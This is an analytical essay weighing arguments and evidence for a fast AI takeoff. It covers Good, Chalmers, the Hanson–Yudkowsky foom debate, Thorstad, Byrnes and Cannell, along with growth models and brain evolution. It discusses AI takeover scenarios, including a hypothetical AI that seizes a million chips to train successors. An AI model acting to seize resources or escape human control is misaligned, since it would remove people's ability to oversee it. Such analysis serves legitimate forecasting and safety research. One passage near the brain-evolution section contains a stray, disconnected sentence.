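# Evidence for and against a fast AI takeoff, and how it compares with the evidence for settled physics

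## What a fast takeoff is and what would count as evidence for it

A fast AI takeoff is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, so quickly that progress that used to take years takes months or less. The usual reason for expecting one is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. If that loop is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating, the result is an intelligence explosion. Nobody has observed one, and the case for and against a fast takeoff rests on arguments, analogies, models and a growing number of measurements, which differ greatly in what they can establish.

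The idea is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, records a 1951 remark by Alan Turing that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The most quoted version is from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine that would outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is part of that work, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* preserves this proviso.

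Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. That forecast failed, but his argument survives because it doesn't specify dates or speeds. When the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument with numbered premises in *The Singularity* (2010), he had to add the word "soon" himself. He stipulated that each step up from human-level AI would follow "within decades", while allowing that the last one might take only years.

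In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated fast takeoff in a long series of blog posts, which fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability", which he called foom. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, and "local" to mean that one system would become far smarter than anything else and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to the speed, while Hanson objected to the idea that a single system would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

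Researchers today usually defend a milder claim than Yudkowsky's. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Several companies could go through this at the same time, and it could last a year or two. That outcome would support Chan and colleagues and refute Yudkowsky, so "foom" is best reserved for Yudkowsky's version. The length of a takeoff also depends on when one starts counting, which is why the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the foom scenario at anywhere from a few hours to a few years.

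### How developers build and improve AI models

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers show a network enormous amounts of text, and a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. At the leading companies, a training run can last three months or more. Developers then make further adjustments, called post-training, to turn the text predictor into something useful. For mathematics and programming, the model attempts problems that a computer can check, and post-training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Material that models generate for training is called synthetic data.

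All of this uses compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Companies need it to train models, run them for users, and test research ideas. They can buy more chips, but factories and data centres take years to build. They can also improve algorithmic efficiency, which means finding methods that need less compute for the same performance. If reaching a certain test score takes 1,000 chips for a month this year, and better methods cut that to 250 chips for a month next year, algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled, or doubled twice.

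The distinction matters because better software can be used in AI research immediately. A company that trains a more capable or more efficient model today can set it to AI research tomorrow, on the same machines. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code drive progress while the number of chips stays fixed. More efficient models also let the same chips run more copies. Once AI does all of the research, they estimate, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

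### Four claims that travel together

"AI will improve itself and take off" bundles four claims:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up sustains itself, each improvement bringing on the next, so that progress keeps accelerating.
3. The acceleration is fast: years of progress fit into months.
4. It is local: one project or system pulls far ahead of everyone else.

Evidence that AI speeds up research is the easiest to collect, because anyone can time a programmer working with and without an AI assistant. People then tend to cite it for the other three claims, which it doesn't support.

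Some programs have sped up their own improvement, but the improvement did not sustain itself and they did not take off. An optimising compiler turns human-written code into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. In Yudkowsky's account, a compiler given its own code rewrites itself, becomes perhaps 50 percent faster, and never improves again. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for revising its own rules of thumb, managed a few rounds of revision before it also stopped improving.

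A small calculation shows how much can hang on one assumption. Chalmers quotes an early argument of Yudkowsky's in which computer designers double computing speed with every two years of work. Once the designers are themselves computer programs, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

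If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, at least until physical limits stop them. This assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of work. If each one requires twice as much work as the last, the designers' extra speed only offsets the extra work, so each doubling still takes two years and progress doesn't accelerate. (Yudkowsky had disowned this argument from hardware trends well before 2010.) Economists express the balance between faster research and harder problems as a single number, r, the returns to research effort.

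Even if the loop sustains itself, it may still be slow, so someone who shows that the feedback exists still has to measure how strong it is. For example, if a savings account pays 1 percent in the first year and the rate rises by a hundredth of a percentage point every year after that, the balance grows at an accelerating rate but takes about 55 years to double. Progress can also be fast without self-sustaining growth. A one-time tenfold boost to research would fit a year of progress into about five weeks, and the pace would then stay constant.

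Hanson's example for locality was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in the early 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a team devoted to doing that. In 1968 the team showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It was a good candidate to pull far ahead of everyone else by using its tools to build better ones, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and others took up its ideas. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the minds that made them. Whoever is right, a technology can speed up its own development and still enrich a whole industry more than its inventor.

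### The demand for data

In 2010 a user of the web forum LessWrong called XiXiDu posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* The SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. XiXiDu gave the institute money, but its case seemed to XiXiDu like a set of estimates that supported each other, "a castle in the air". XiXiDu asked what data the probabilities were based on.

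Yudkowsky replied in the comments that one should compare the world in which people build AIs that don't go foom with the world in which they do, and ask which makes more sense. He said the supporting arguments were in the debate with Hanson and asked, "Do you have better data from somewhere else?" He added that suspending judgement was not a realistic policy.

This did not satisfy XiXiDu, who asked, "Where are the formulas? What are the variables?" XiXiDu wrote that with evolution, the conclusion follows closely from the evidence, whereas the institute seemed to base untested hypotheses on other untested hypotheses. XiXiDu added that if someone announced that a particle collider might destroy the universe, people would ask what unaffiliated experts thought, and that demanding better data would be a poor answer there too.

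Another commenter asked who would be insane enough to run an experiment on destroying the world. This commenter argued that evidence is not limited to past experimental results, and that in such a case one has to rely on consistent reasoning well grounded in known physics. A third pointed to chess, where the program Rybka had a rating of 3265, compared with Garry Kasparov's best of 2851. XiXiDu thought chess was too narrow to settle much. Chess offered some evidence on whether machines can surpass people at something, but hardly any on how quickly they would go on to surpass people at everything.

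The commenter was right that experiments are not the only evidence. Geologists, for example, know about ice ages without having produced one. But many false stories are consistent with each other and with physics, so consistency alone is weak evidence. Yudkowsky's comparison of two worlds has a related gap. Asking which world makes more sense helps a person judge how plausible each is to begin with, but it doesn't identify an observation that would differ between them.

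XiXiDu had a strong point in asking for formulas, since they mostly did not exist yet. Yudkowsky's own later report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes a 2010 survey in which the researcher Anders Sandberg found "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur.

### How much an observation counts

The likelihood ratio is a standard statistical measure of how strongly an observation supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

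Suppose someone wakes up and wonders whether it rained in the night. It rains on about one night in five at this time of year, so the odds of rain start at 1 to 4. The pavement outside is wet. It is wet after 90 percent of rainy nights, and after 30 percent of dry nights because a street-cleaning lorry often comes past. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the starting odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, so the wet pavement raises the probability of rain from about 20 percent to about 43 percent, which is still less than half.

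The person then notices that the roof of a parked car is also wet. If rain wets a car's roof 90 percent of the time and the lorry does so 6 percent of the time, this observation multiplies the odds of rain by 15. They become 45 to 4, a probability of about 92 percent. Seeing wet pavement across the street instead would have changed the odds very little, because the lorry wets both sides. Ten observations can be hardly stronger evidence than one if the same alternative explanation accounts for all of them.

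The method needs a starting probability above zero. Good, a Bayesian statistician, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that new data could in principle change his mind, according to an article in Gizmodo. People who disagree about takeoff often start from very different odds, but they can still agree on a likelihood ratio, and strong enough evidence would bring their odds closer together.

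Reports that programmers at an AI company finish their work in half the time are weak evidence for a fast takeoff, because we would expect them almost as much if AI turned out to be a very good tool whose benefits level off. Stronger evidence would be algorithmic progress that keeps speeding up, year after year, while the number of chips and human researchers stays flat. That would be hard to explain if the gains were fading. If AI took over most of the research and efficiency kept improving at the old rate, that would count against a fast takeoff. Evidence for a local takeoff would have to include a widening gap between the leading developer and the rest, which a rising pace across the whole industry does not show.

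People on both sides draw on very different kinds of evidence. Some of it is pure argument about what intelligence is and how far it can go. Some is analogy with the evolution of the human brain or the Industrial Revolution. Economists use growth models to work out the conditions under which progress would feed on itself, and others use historical data to estimate whether those conditions hold. Now that AI systems can do research, people also test them on research tasks and measure how much faster work goes inside the companies that build them. Evidence on locality comes from the history of individuals and small teams who got ahead of a whole field. People also cite expert judgement and the record of earlier forecasts. Few of the observations about takeoff separate the rival hypotheses nearly as cleanly as measurements of starlight and planetary orbits tested general relativity, where a rival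 theory predicted different numbers.

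## Arguments from the nature of intelligence

Good's argument has a gap. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better. That machine might then improve on itself by half as much, and the series could continue forever without producing much total improvement. Chalmers closed the gap with an explicit premise, and much of the later disagreement is about whether that premise, or something like it, is true.

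### Do better designers build better designers?

Chalmers writes AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for a system at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His route from the first to the second is roughly this:

1. Someone builds an AI+ that is more intelligent than its creators by a certain amount.
2. A system that is more intelligent than its creator by that amount can create one that is more intelligent than itself by at least as much.
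3. Systems use this ability unless something stops them, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build successors.
4. Enough of these steps add up to AI++.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. That premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

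If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the one before, the original system's 49th successor is more than a hundred times as capable as the original. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, no successor will ever be more than about 21 percent more capable than the original.

Neither pattern includes a timescale. To conclude "soon" rather than just "eventually", Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than brains. Even with faster hardware, 49 generations would take about half a century if each took a year to build and test.

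Chalmers supports proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in design ability determined whether the result was a computer or nothing important. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it can't show that the returns hold up over dozens of generations. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but still unable to design a computer, so the example is about design skill rather than intelligence.

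Chalmers has a good answer to the second complaint. The argument works for any ability that helps create more of itself, such as programming, provided the abilities people care about rise along with it. He has no comparable answer to the first complaint. In a later reply to 26 commentaries on his article, he wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it.

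The same reply includes a parody that Chalmers heard from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. In it, a superteacher is someone whom we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. People have trained teachers for thousands of years without such an explosion, probably because a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and because a pupil's brain limits how much they can improve. AI designers can enlarge or replace the "brain", so the two cases may differ. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish that an explosion would happen.

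Chalmers's argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. He admits that if it succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether a single scale makes sense, since a system can be outstanding at some tasks and fail at seemingly obvious ones.

Thorstad's argument against a fast takeoff also depends on how progress is measured. He points out that the computing power applied to chess, Go and weather prediction grew exponentially while performance rose at best linearly. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, so a program that gains 400 points every decade multiplies that ratio by ten every decade against a fixed opponent. Its progress is linear in rating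 points but exponential in that ratio. For takeoff, the useful measure is how much AI research a system gets done, and chess ratings are a poor guide to that.

### Rewriting the improver

Yudkowsky's main argument in the 2008 debate with Hanson does not need a scale of intelligence. It starts from the claim that self-improving AI differs in kind from earlier innovation:

1. In the past, whatever did the improving stayed roughly the same. Natural selection worked in much the same way for billions of years, and science and industry grew while human brains hardly changed.
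2. An AI that can do AI research can rewrite the part of itself that makes the improvements.
3. When improvements feed back into the improver, progress either dies out quickly or runs away. Steady growth would require returns that diminish at just the right rate.
4. Above some level of ability, enough improvements are within reach that progress does not die out.

Few people dispute the second premise. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, because the compilers and the EURISKO program described earlier also fed their improvements back into themselves, and they stopped improving.

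The third premise is partly right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each improvement makes k further improvements possible on average. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of 2, including the first. If k is 0.9 the total is 10, and if k is 0.99 it is 100. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small difference in k can therefore separate a minor gain from an explosion. But k need not stay constant. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so k could start above 1 and then fall below it, causing a burst of progress that ends. The size of the burst depends on how quickly k falls.

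Hanson replied that economies have long improved their own means of improvement. Better tools help people make better tools, and engineers use computers to design computers, yet growth has usually been fairly steady. Yudkowsky answered, correctly, that every one of those loops included an unchanged human brain, but we can't infer from this how much faster the loop would run without the brain.

Thorstad's case against a singularity is mostly an attack on the fourth premise:

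1. A singularity requires growth that stays exponential or faster until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.
2. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Finite resources and physical laws close off many routes to improvement.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.
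6. Growth will therefore probably slow down too early, and anyone who says otherwise owes us very strong evidence.

Thorstad compares finding ideas to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI does not help, because the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain and not from the researchers. This is a strong argument, and the history of drug development and computer chips supports it. But AI could also increase the number of researchers by a factor of a thousand. Whether the rate of discovery then rises or falls depends on whether ideas become harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows.

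The bottleneck objection has some arithmetic behind it. If nine-tenths of a job can go faster and one-tenth cannot, even infinite speed on the nine-tenths makes the whole job only ten times faster. Speeding up the nine-tenths by a factor of ten makes the whole job about 5.3 times faster:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3

Thorstad is right that a bottleneck rules out unlimited acceleration. It doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, since research that goes ten times faster makes a decade's progress in a year. Preventing that would require a much tighter bottleneck. For example, if half of the work cannot be sped up, research can go at most twice as fast.

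This points to a weakness in Thorstad's conclusion, or at least a limit on its scope. His first premise sets a very high threshold, so the objections only need to show that growth slows before reaching it. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The milder definition of an intelligence explosion, in which years of advances fit into months, requires something closer to that.

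Thorstad argues well against the stronger version. He recalls a famous 1960 model that projected an infinite world population by 2026, whereas the population is now a little over 8 billion. He also examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose fastest growth scenario assumes that a system becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom supported this assumption by saying that computer performance had doubled regularly under roughly constant effort. But Thorstad notes that chip makers had to do far more research over time to sustain the doublings.

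### One algorithm or a great many parts

Behind the dispute about returns lies a disagreement about what makes a mind capable. Hanson's position in the debate was roughly this:

1. A system's ability comes mostly from its content, meaning a huge stock of facts, skills, methods and tools, and only to a small extent from its overall design.
2. Content accumulates in small pieces, which many people and firms produce, copy and trade.
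3. A single project therefore can't get far ahead by finding a better design, because it would still lack most of the content.

Everything here depends on the first premise. The neuroscience-minded AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes rejects it outright. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends the old picture of a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team suddenly builds a superhuman AI on very little hardware:

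1. The human brain runs a learning algorithm that is good enough for farming, science and running companies.
2. The algorithm is fairly simple. It has to fit in the genome, and the cortex, which Byrnes considers the main source of human intelligence, consists of about 100 million similar units.
3. Nobody has discovered it yet, and large language models, the kind of AI that learns mainly from text, do not have it.
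4. Once researchers discover it, a human-level system will need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card, even for training.
5. From the first impressive results, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work will lead to superintelligence.

Someone who accepts all five should expect a sudden and local takeoff, even without recursive self-improvement. Byrnes argues that 8 billion people share one brain design, which doesn't have to change for one of them to learn industrial design or how to steer a robot.

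The brain is good evidence for the first premise and fair evidence for the second, but much weaker evidence for the fifth, which is the premise that implies a sudden takeoff. The genome is short, but the learner it specifies needs decades of experience and teaching. A short algorithm can also take years of engineering to get working. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is, as he acknowledges, a guess.

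One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it already. Byrnes replies that valuable ideas sometimes go undiscovered for a long time. People could have put wheels on suitcases much earlier than they did, and researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies where a lot of money is at stake.

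Another objection is that language models will find the new algorithm themselves as they gradually take over research. Byrnes doubts this, and expects them to be helpful research tools in the way that Google is. He also says he doesn't much care who makes the discovery, since he worries about what comes after. That is fair, but a new algorithm has less of a head start if there are already many very capable AI researchers than if it comes from a small, obscure project in 2025.

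Go offers a test of how much accumulated knowledge matters. Human players learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger players. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo Zero had neither, yet became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days. He asks why broader abilities should be different, given that human civilisation also taught itself and "didn't learn from aliens".

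The engineer Jacob Cannell answers that AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any human could in a lifetime. Go is also a tiny world with exact rules, so a program can generate all the experience it needs. Nobody can simulate chemistry, commerce or politics that accurately. Mathematics and programming are more like Go, because a computer can check the results. AI research falls in between, since much of it is programming but its experiments can be slow and expensive.

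Today's language models do not clearly support either Hanson or Yudkowsky. They depend on an enormous stock of human writing, as Hanson would expect. But they learn from all of it with one general method, and a company can copy a trained model onto another machine in minutes.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, went further than Hanson in a 2017 essay called *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's own summary, and the argument can be set out like this:

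1. Intelligence is always specialised for a particular body and environment, so there is no general intelligence to increase.
2. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation.
3. The environment, and not the brain, currently limits what people can achieve.
4. Improving a brain, or a program, on its own will therefore not cause an explosion.

For the first premise Chollet relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats chance when one averages over all possible problems. MIRI's reply explains why this matters so little, using a rule for predicting coin tosses that goes back to the 18th century. If a coin has come up heads M times and tails N times, the rule gives the next toss this probability of heads:

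(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

A rule that estimates a coin's bias from past tosses will, after 150 heads and 75 tails, put the chance of heads at about two-thirds. It works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance. A person is more general still, and will notice if the tosses repeat in the order heads, tails, tails. None of these predictors would beat chance if every sequence were equally likely, but the real world is full of patterns that make prediction possible.

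Chollet also asks whether a human brain could survive in an octopus's body. Yudkowsky answers that perhaps it couldn't, but people could learn to control a robot octopus from a console, and people have walked on the Moon, which no octopus has done. The theorem therefore doesn't show that general ability is impossible.

The third premise is harder to dismiss. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, an essay criticising the case for foom, imagines sending 100 leading scientists and military strategists back to ancient Rome with machine guns. They would know far more than the Romans, but they would run out of ammunition and could not make a smartphone without an industrial civilisation behind them. The essay also asks how much a Babylonian mathematician would discover on a supercomputer. Thinking a million times faster does not make an experiment on plants or metals finish sooner.

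Waiting for physical experiments is a serious obstacle to a fast takeoff, but less of one to rapid progress in AI itself. AI experiments run on computers, so researchers do not have to wait for slow processes like crop growth. They do have to wait for chips, and a program cannot get more chips just by thinking faster.

### How close the brain is to its limits

If human brains were already near the best that physics allows, there would be little room for an explosion above them. Cannell, who thinks foom is possible but unlikely, made a version of this case in 2023:

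1. A large jump in intelligence needs far more computing hardware, far more efficient hardware or far more efficient software.
2. The brain is already close to the best available trade-off between energy, size and speed, so hardware offers no easy jump.
3. Chip production takes months or years to expand.
4. Evolution and AI researchers searched separately and both arrived at neural networks, so a hidden method that is thousands of times better is improbable.
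5. AI will therefore not leap far beyond humans within days or weeks.

Yudkowsky suggested that the brain is about a million times less efficient than it could be. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second at its synapses, using about 10 watts. By Cannell's estimate, a million-fold improvement would leave roughly one electronvolt per operation, too little for reliable conventional computing.

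That may well be right, but it limits a machine's energy efficiency more than its ability, because a data centre can draw millions of times as much power as a brain.

Cannell's estimate of training time is more relevant. He estimated that training a human-level system requires 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and assumed that an AI had seized a million top-end chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together, the chips would do about 10²⁶ operations a day. If reaching human level takes 10²⁶ operations and the next level up takes ten times as many, training the next level would take more than a week.

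The stock of chips has grown a lot since 2023, so the exact figures are out of date. The reasoning still counts against a takeoff within hours, at least for systems that need a new training run at every step, but not against a year-long takeoff.

Cannell says that most of the uncertainty is in software, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. A natural reply is that Einstein's brain used about as much energy as anyone else's and produced far more physics, so efficient hardware can evidently achieve very different results. Chalmers similarly argues that evolution produced human intelligence only recently, and it would be surprising if it had already come close to the upper limit. Even if it had, he argues, a being that could do in one second what took the Manhattan Project's scientists years would be far beyond us through speed alone.

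Byrnes and Cannell both reason from the human brain but disagree widely about how much computing power a brain-like AI would need. Byrnes thinks it would need a thousandth of what developers used to train language models in 2022. Cannell thinks it would need about as much as the largest models of 2023. The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible on about 10 watts, but not how many operations a computer needs to match it.

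### Multiplying the steps

Some critics don't attack any single premise. They say that a fast takeoff requires so many things to go a certain way that it must be improbable. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* lists five requirements:

1. Fast recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default result of creating a general AI.
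5. People develop general AI quickly.

The probability of foom is then the probability that all five are true. The essay doesn't assign numbers, but suppose each has a probability of 80 percent:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The five steps are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities understates the probability of the conclusion. Anything economically feasible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. If economic feasibility has a probability of 80 percent, the first three steps together also have a probability of 80 percent, rather than the 51 percent that multiplication gives. Even if the other two steps are independent, at 80 percent each, the probability of all five is 51 percent rather than 33 percent.

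If five steps each have a probability of 80 percent, the probability that all five are true can be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent. It is 80 percent if the steps must be either all true or all false, and 0 if exactly one must be false and each is equally likely to be that one. The correct method is to estimate how likely each step is *given that the earlier ones are true*. If the first step has a probability of 80 percent and each later one has a probability of 95 percent given the earlier ones, the probability that all five are true is about 65 percent.

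There may also be several routes to a fast takeoff. AI could improve its own algorithms, someone could find Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, or a company could run vast numbers of fast copies of a human-level system. If each of these three routes has a 33 percent chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 70 percent. The routes probably share some steps, though. If two of the five steps are common to all three, the chance drops to about 57 percent.

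These percentages show that the number of steps on a list is, by itself, very weak evidence of how likely a claim is, since anyone can split a claim into more steps to make it look less likely. They are not estimates of the chance of a takeoff. The objection does weaken a specific story such as Yudkowsky's foom, which needs the takeoff to be both extremely fast and local, because each added detail can only lower the probability.

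### What reasoning alone can settle

Argument alone can show that nothing in logic or known physics forbids an intelligence explosion. Attempts to prove that one is impossible have failed. Selmer Bringsjord, for example, argued in a response to Chalmers that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers replied that ordinary computation already allows for intelligence ranging from that of mice to that of Einstein, and nobody has given a reason to think that humans are near the limit of what it allows.

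Even if an intelligence explosion is possible, it may never happen, because the returns to AI research may be too small. Doubling the research effort might quadruple the efficiency of AI software, or it might raise it by only a tenth. Philosophical arguments about intelligence are consistent with both results, so choosing between them requires evidence of how much progress past research has produced.

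## Analogies from evolution, economic history and technology

Until recently no AI could do research, so people looked for evidence about takeoff in older cases of fast growth. Yudkowsky, Hanson and their successors cite mostly the same cases: the evolution of the human brain, the growth of the world economy, and inventions from ships to chess programs. They agree on many of the facts but disagree about what caused them.

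### The human brain

Humans have about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees and far more influence on the world. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky puts the time from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a fairly small brain, to *Homo erectus* at about 3.2 million years, and the time from *Homo erectus* to modern humans at about 1.8 million. If each improvement had been ten times harder to find than the last, the second period should have been much longer than the first. Yudkowsky infers that the returns to improving a brain did not fall off sharply.

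Those are only three names in the fossil record, though, and most of the improvement could have come in the first stretch. Yudkowsky has a better argument about energy. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows the same thinking on 19 percent. If more thinking were of little use, natural selection would favor a smaller brain, leaving more energy for something else, such as the immune system. But brains grew, so extra brain tissue must have kept adding more to fitness than the same energy would have added elsewhere.

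Other explanations also fit the steady improvement in brains. Selection may have come to favour better brains more strongly as our ancestors increasingly competed by outwitting each other. Their population also grew, and a larger population produces more mutations for selection to work on. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) estimates that it rose from about 10,000 two million years ago to perhaps half a million by 750,000 years ago. If brains improved steadily only because more and more selection went into improving them, the returns to that selection were falling.

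Population genetics limits how far they can have fallen. A mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to everyone. In a population of N, that takes about this many generations:

2 ln(N) / s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations to do so. With an advantage of 0.1 percent, the chance is 0.2 percent and the mutation needs about 26,000 generations, or more than half a million years. If useful mutations had become that weak, brains would hardly have changed. This is a good reply, but the advantages are in reproductive success rather than intelligence. As Yudkowsky admits, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring if people preferred the cleverest mates.

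Culture may account for much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because it let each generation start from what earlier ones had learned. That may have been a one-time gain. Language models already learn from humanity's accumulated writing, so they may not get a second gain of the same kind.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has another explanation, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates with a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, sales soar. Natural selection had not favoured chimpanzees that invented technology, so a few simple changes could make their descendants far better at it. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, so they are unlikely to miss such an easy gain for long. Yudkowsky replies that humans weren't selected for nuclear engineering either. Brains that evolved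 for making handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build reactors, and an AI could cross a similar threshold.

I find Christiano's point persuasive as far as it goes, because it identifies a real difference between natural selection and a company with customers.

 They still have no way of knowing in advance which missing ability would matter most, so surprises remain possible.

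The human case was also local, since one species left all the others behind. *The Curve of Capability*, an essay arguing that foom has already happened once and won't happen again, points out that species can't copy each other's genes. Dolphins couldn't borrow the useful parts of the human brain, but engineers borrow each other's ideas all the time.

The fossil record is fair evidence against each step up in intelligence being ten times harder than the last, at least up to the human level, where the record ends. It is poor evidence about how fast an AI takeoff would be, because natural selection works blindly over thousands of generations and engineers do not.

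### The world economy

The 1960 model that projected an infinite population in 2026 comes from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, who even gave a date, Friday 13 November. The date was partly a joke, but the model fitted two thousand years of population estimates well, and later researchers have worked with the same basic equation:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is the size of the population or the economy, s is a constant, and B describes how strongly growth speeds up as y gets larger. If B is 0, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If B is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With any B above 0, the doubling times add up to a finite time, so y reaches infinity on a definite date.

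Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, found that for most of history the growth rate of the population was proportional to its size, which means a B of about 1. Kremer's explanation is that more people have more ideas, and better technology then feeds more people.

David Roodman of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy fitted a version with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman's B is about 0.55, so each doubling should take about 68 percent as long as the last. The model's output reaches infinity around 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but takes the result as a sign that growth could become explosive again, most plausibly through AI.

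Some of the model's predictions have been far off. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the histories Roodman simulated from earlier data. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and it has been surprisingly low since 1990. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, but it would have to double again in about nine years to follow Roodman's curve.

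A likely reason for the slowdown is that people had fewer children as they got richer, so extra output stopped producing extra people with ideas. If AI can do the work of researchers, extra output could pay for more AI researchers, and growth might accelerate again. The slowdown is evidence that this kind of feedback can stop, but weaker evidence that it would not restart.

Hanson reads the same history as a series of separate growth modes. Within each one the economy doubles at a steady pace, until a much faster mode takes over. These are the modes in the version Hanson prefers:

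| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The actual economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, which in the model is the result of a slow transition from farming to industry. Industry grows 144 times faster than farming in the model. If the next mode is 144 times faster again, the economy will double every 2.3 weeks.

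But Hanson's other version fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. It includes an extra mode between farming and industry, and implies the next doubling time could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 4 years, depending on which past transition the next one resembles. Hanson also checked what each version would have predicted in 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the next century. The version with the extra mode predicted 35-fold growth, and the one Hanson prefers predicted only 22-fold. With so few transitions to learn from, a forecast of 2.3 weeks is far too precise.

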